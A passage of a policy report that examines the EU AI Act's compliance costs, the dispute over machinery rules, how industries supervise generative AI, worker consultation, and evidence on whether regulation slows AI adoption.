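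The Commission also estimated that companies *using* a high-risk system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. At an assumed labour cost of €40 an hour, this pays for 125 to 200 hours, or less than one hour per working day. In the earlier inspection example, checking 2,093 flagged parts at 30 seconds each would take more than 17 hours per batch. A factory that makes 50 batches a year would spend about €35,000 on these checks, more than four times the Commission's upper estimate.

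However, not all of that would be a cost of regulation. The inspector saves almost 2,000 good parts per batch from being scrapped, so the factory might well employ one even if the law didn't require it. An estimate should include only the work that a company does because of the law, and few companies can say exactly how much that is.

Delays may cost companies more than documentation does. If an AI system would save a factory €10,000 a month, a seven-month wait for an assessment costs €70,000, nearly five times the Commission's highest figure for a supplier's compliance and verification. Late standards and a shortage of assessment bodies matter so much because they cause such delays. Postponing the high-risk duties avoids a queue for now, but one could form in 2028 if there are still too few qualified assessors.

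### Should machinery have its own AI rules?

Cost and duplication were central to the dispute over applying the AI Act to machinery. The dispute ended when the Digital Omnibus removed most of the Act's direct duties for AI in machines. The German machine builders' association, VDMA, had campaigned against regulating the same product twice. In July 2025, Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, told the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that overlapping and sometimes contradictory rules were holding back AI in Europe.

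A machine builder would understandably object to doing the same work under two laws. Under the original plan, the maker of a camera that stops a metal press when it detects a hand would have had to assess the risks, write technical documentation and arrange logging under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The two laws define a safety component differently and require records to be kept for different periods, so an engineer could satisfy one and overlook a detail in the other without making the press any less safe.

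The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) made the opposing case in Social Europe in 2026, arguing that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. This is partly right, since the Act let manufacturers combine the documents and assessments for both laws. That would have saved much of the paperwork, but manufacturers would still have had to reconcile two sets of definitions and standards.

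ETUC describes an imaginary forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind boxes, the AI fails to recognise a person, and the driver has to brake. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. ETUC wants the Commission to carry every relevant safeguard over into the machinery rules, publish a timetable, and involve unions and safety experts. It also insists that responsibility stay with the companies that design, make and deploy such equipment, and not shift to the workers who use it.

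Some of ETUC's criticism goes too far. ETUC says the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, which overlooks the rules on self-evolving machines. It also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking, but a brake meant to prevent collisions clearly qualifies under the wording adopted in July. The bigger risk for the forklift is that the meaning of "self-evolving" is unsettled. That meaning may determine both whether the rules on self-evolving machines cover the forklift's AI and whether the forklift needs the outside assessment that makes a system high-risk.

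ETUC's complaint about waiting until August 2028 is stronger than it first appears because manufacturers are already designing the machines they will sell that year, even though workers lose no AI Act protection in the meantime. If the Commission finishes its detailed rules as late as the law allows, manufacturers will have about four months to adapt. Machine builders who wanted simpler rules would then face a long period of uncertainty, which they had also complained about.

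### How do companies supervise generative AI now?

In critical industries, companies are adopting generative AI before they have agreed on how to supervise it. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. About a third worked in safety-critical or regulated fields, such as car safety systems, defence and underwater vehicles. The interviews were mostly about AI that helps develop software, and partly about AI inside products.

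Human approval was the norm almost everywhere. Many of the practitioners expected to move to supervision later, but few organisations had done so. A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry wanted people to approve the AI's actions at first, then step back gradually as confidence in the system grew. The consultant described how engineers gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating its controlled tests, and it strayed off course until its emergency cut-off stopped it.

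The interviews do not show that oversight always slows adoption. A bank required human approval for every AI system and accepted slower progress in exchange for lower risk. At a government digital service, about 94% of development staff used generative AI daily while managers were still writing the policies. Its engineers had designed the system so that the AI never received citizens' personal data, which made rapid adoption easier to accept.

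The lack of a method for demonstrating safety can slow adoption more than a rule does. One architect of driver-assistance systems was aiming for no more than 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, which would take 300 million failure-free hours to demonstrate by testing alone. The architect said that engineers did not yet have the tools to build a convincing safety case for AI at that level. Removing the paperwork would not provide those tools. In defence, however, another practitioner said that the law, not the technology, prevented looser supervision of lethal decisions.

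Bosch and colleagues hypothesize that an AI system is dangerous when it has too much authority for the protection around it, and that more protection than its authority requires causes needless delay. This idea is useful for looking for wasteful requirements, but the researchers recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and 18 interviews cannot establish how common each combination of authority and protection is.

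### Does it help to involve workers?

Factory workers can determine whether an AI project succeeds. The OECD lists resistance from operators among the obstacles to using AI to adjust production processes, and notes that false alarms can make maintenance staff lose trust in a system. An explanation may help a technician understand an alarm, but it won't make up for a system that is usually wrong.

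The best evidence on worker participation comes from an OECD survey, published by Marguerita Lane and colleagues in 2023, of more than 5,000 workers and 2,000 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Workers who used AI were more positive about its effects on their performance and working conditions if their employer consulted workers or their representatives about new technology. But consultation may not be the cause, because well-run companies may both consult their staff and choose better systems.

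Holmes, a manufacturing consultant, recommends that before buying anything, a company ask operators and maintenance managers what problem needs solving. This is one person's opinion, but it makes practical sense, because an operator may know that steam covers a camera every morning, which the supplier's tests would not reveal. If the law only requires the company to inform workers after the purchase, it is too late to use that knowledge.

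Some workers start using AI before their employer formally adopts it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of US firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. The banker whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed described staff copying AI-generated material into their work without recording where it came from. Strict rules for approved systems could make this worse if approval takes months and a chatbot is available immediately.

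### Can anyone isolate the effect of the rules?

Cette and colleagues provide the closest thing to causal evidence. They compared 24 industries in 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025 to see whether companies used less AI where more of them reported a particular obstacle. Their method removes lasting differences between countries and between industries, so Denmark's general enthusiasm for technology, for example, does not distort the result.

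Between 2021 and 2024, extensive use of AI (using at least three kinds) was less common where legal, ethical and privacy concerns were more common. Where these concerns were one standard deviation higher, extensive use was 0.16 standard deviations lower. By 2025 this link had disappeared, and lack of expertise, unsuitable data and incompatible equipment had become the main obstacles.

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, may have eased companies' legal worries. But generative AI spread rapidly over the same period, and companies may have become less cautious because others were using it. The study cannot separate these explanations. It also relies on what companies report, and a company often discovers its legal and technical problems only when it tries to introduce AI. Cette and colleagues tried to correct for this and got similar results.

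The economists also found less AI in highly digital industries in countries with stricter regulation of digital markets. That regulation covers competition, including merger control, rather than safety or oversight, so the result is not direct evidence about the AI Act. They treat the result as only indicative because the rules varied little between countries.

Comparing industries gives a rough check on the claim that strict regulation keeps AI out. Pharmaceutical companies face some of the strictest production rules in Europe, yet 26% of them used AI in 2024, compared with 6% of textile and clothing companies. Oil refining is hazardous and closely regulated, but it had the highest share of companies using AI in production, at 10.7%. Strict rules evidently do not prevent adoption. However, drug makers and refiners tend to be large, with expensive equipment and plenty of data. They may keep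 AI out of their most critical work, and they might use more of it without the rules.

Adoption rates in Europe and the United States are hard to compare because the EU's 20% leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, while the US figure includes them, and the surveys ask different questions. But American factories also lag behind offices in adoption, which suggests that the AI Act is not the main reason for the same gap in Europe, especially as its high-risk duties have not yet begun.

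Researchers will be able to make better comparisons as the duties take effect. The duties for infrastructure begin in December 2027, eight months before those for products such as lifts and pressure equipment. Researchers could compare how AI use changes in the two groups during that period, although it is short for industrial investment. Companies may also rush to sell a design before the deadline, which would make adoption appear to fall afterwards.

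From August 2028, researchers could also compare lifts, to which the AI Act will apply directly, with machinery, which will have its own version of the duties. If that version is as strict as the Act, the comparison will measure the benefit of having one law instead of two, not the effect of oversight and documentation themselves. Britain and Switzerland could serve as outside comparisons, but many of their manufacturers sell to the EU and will have to comply anyway.

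Researchers would also have to measure more than the number of companies that use AI. The exemption for unchanged designs might slow down improvements without reducing that number. And if the requirements keep an unreliable press camera off the market, adoption will fall for a good reason. To distinguish these effects, a survey would have to ask whether a company uses AI in a safety function, when it last updated the system, and how often the system has failed.
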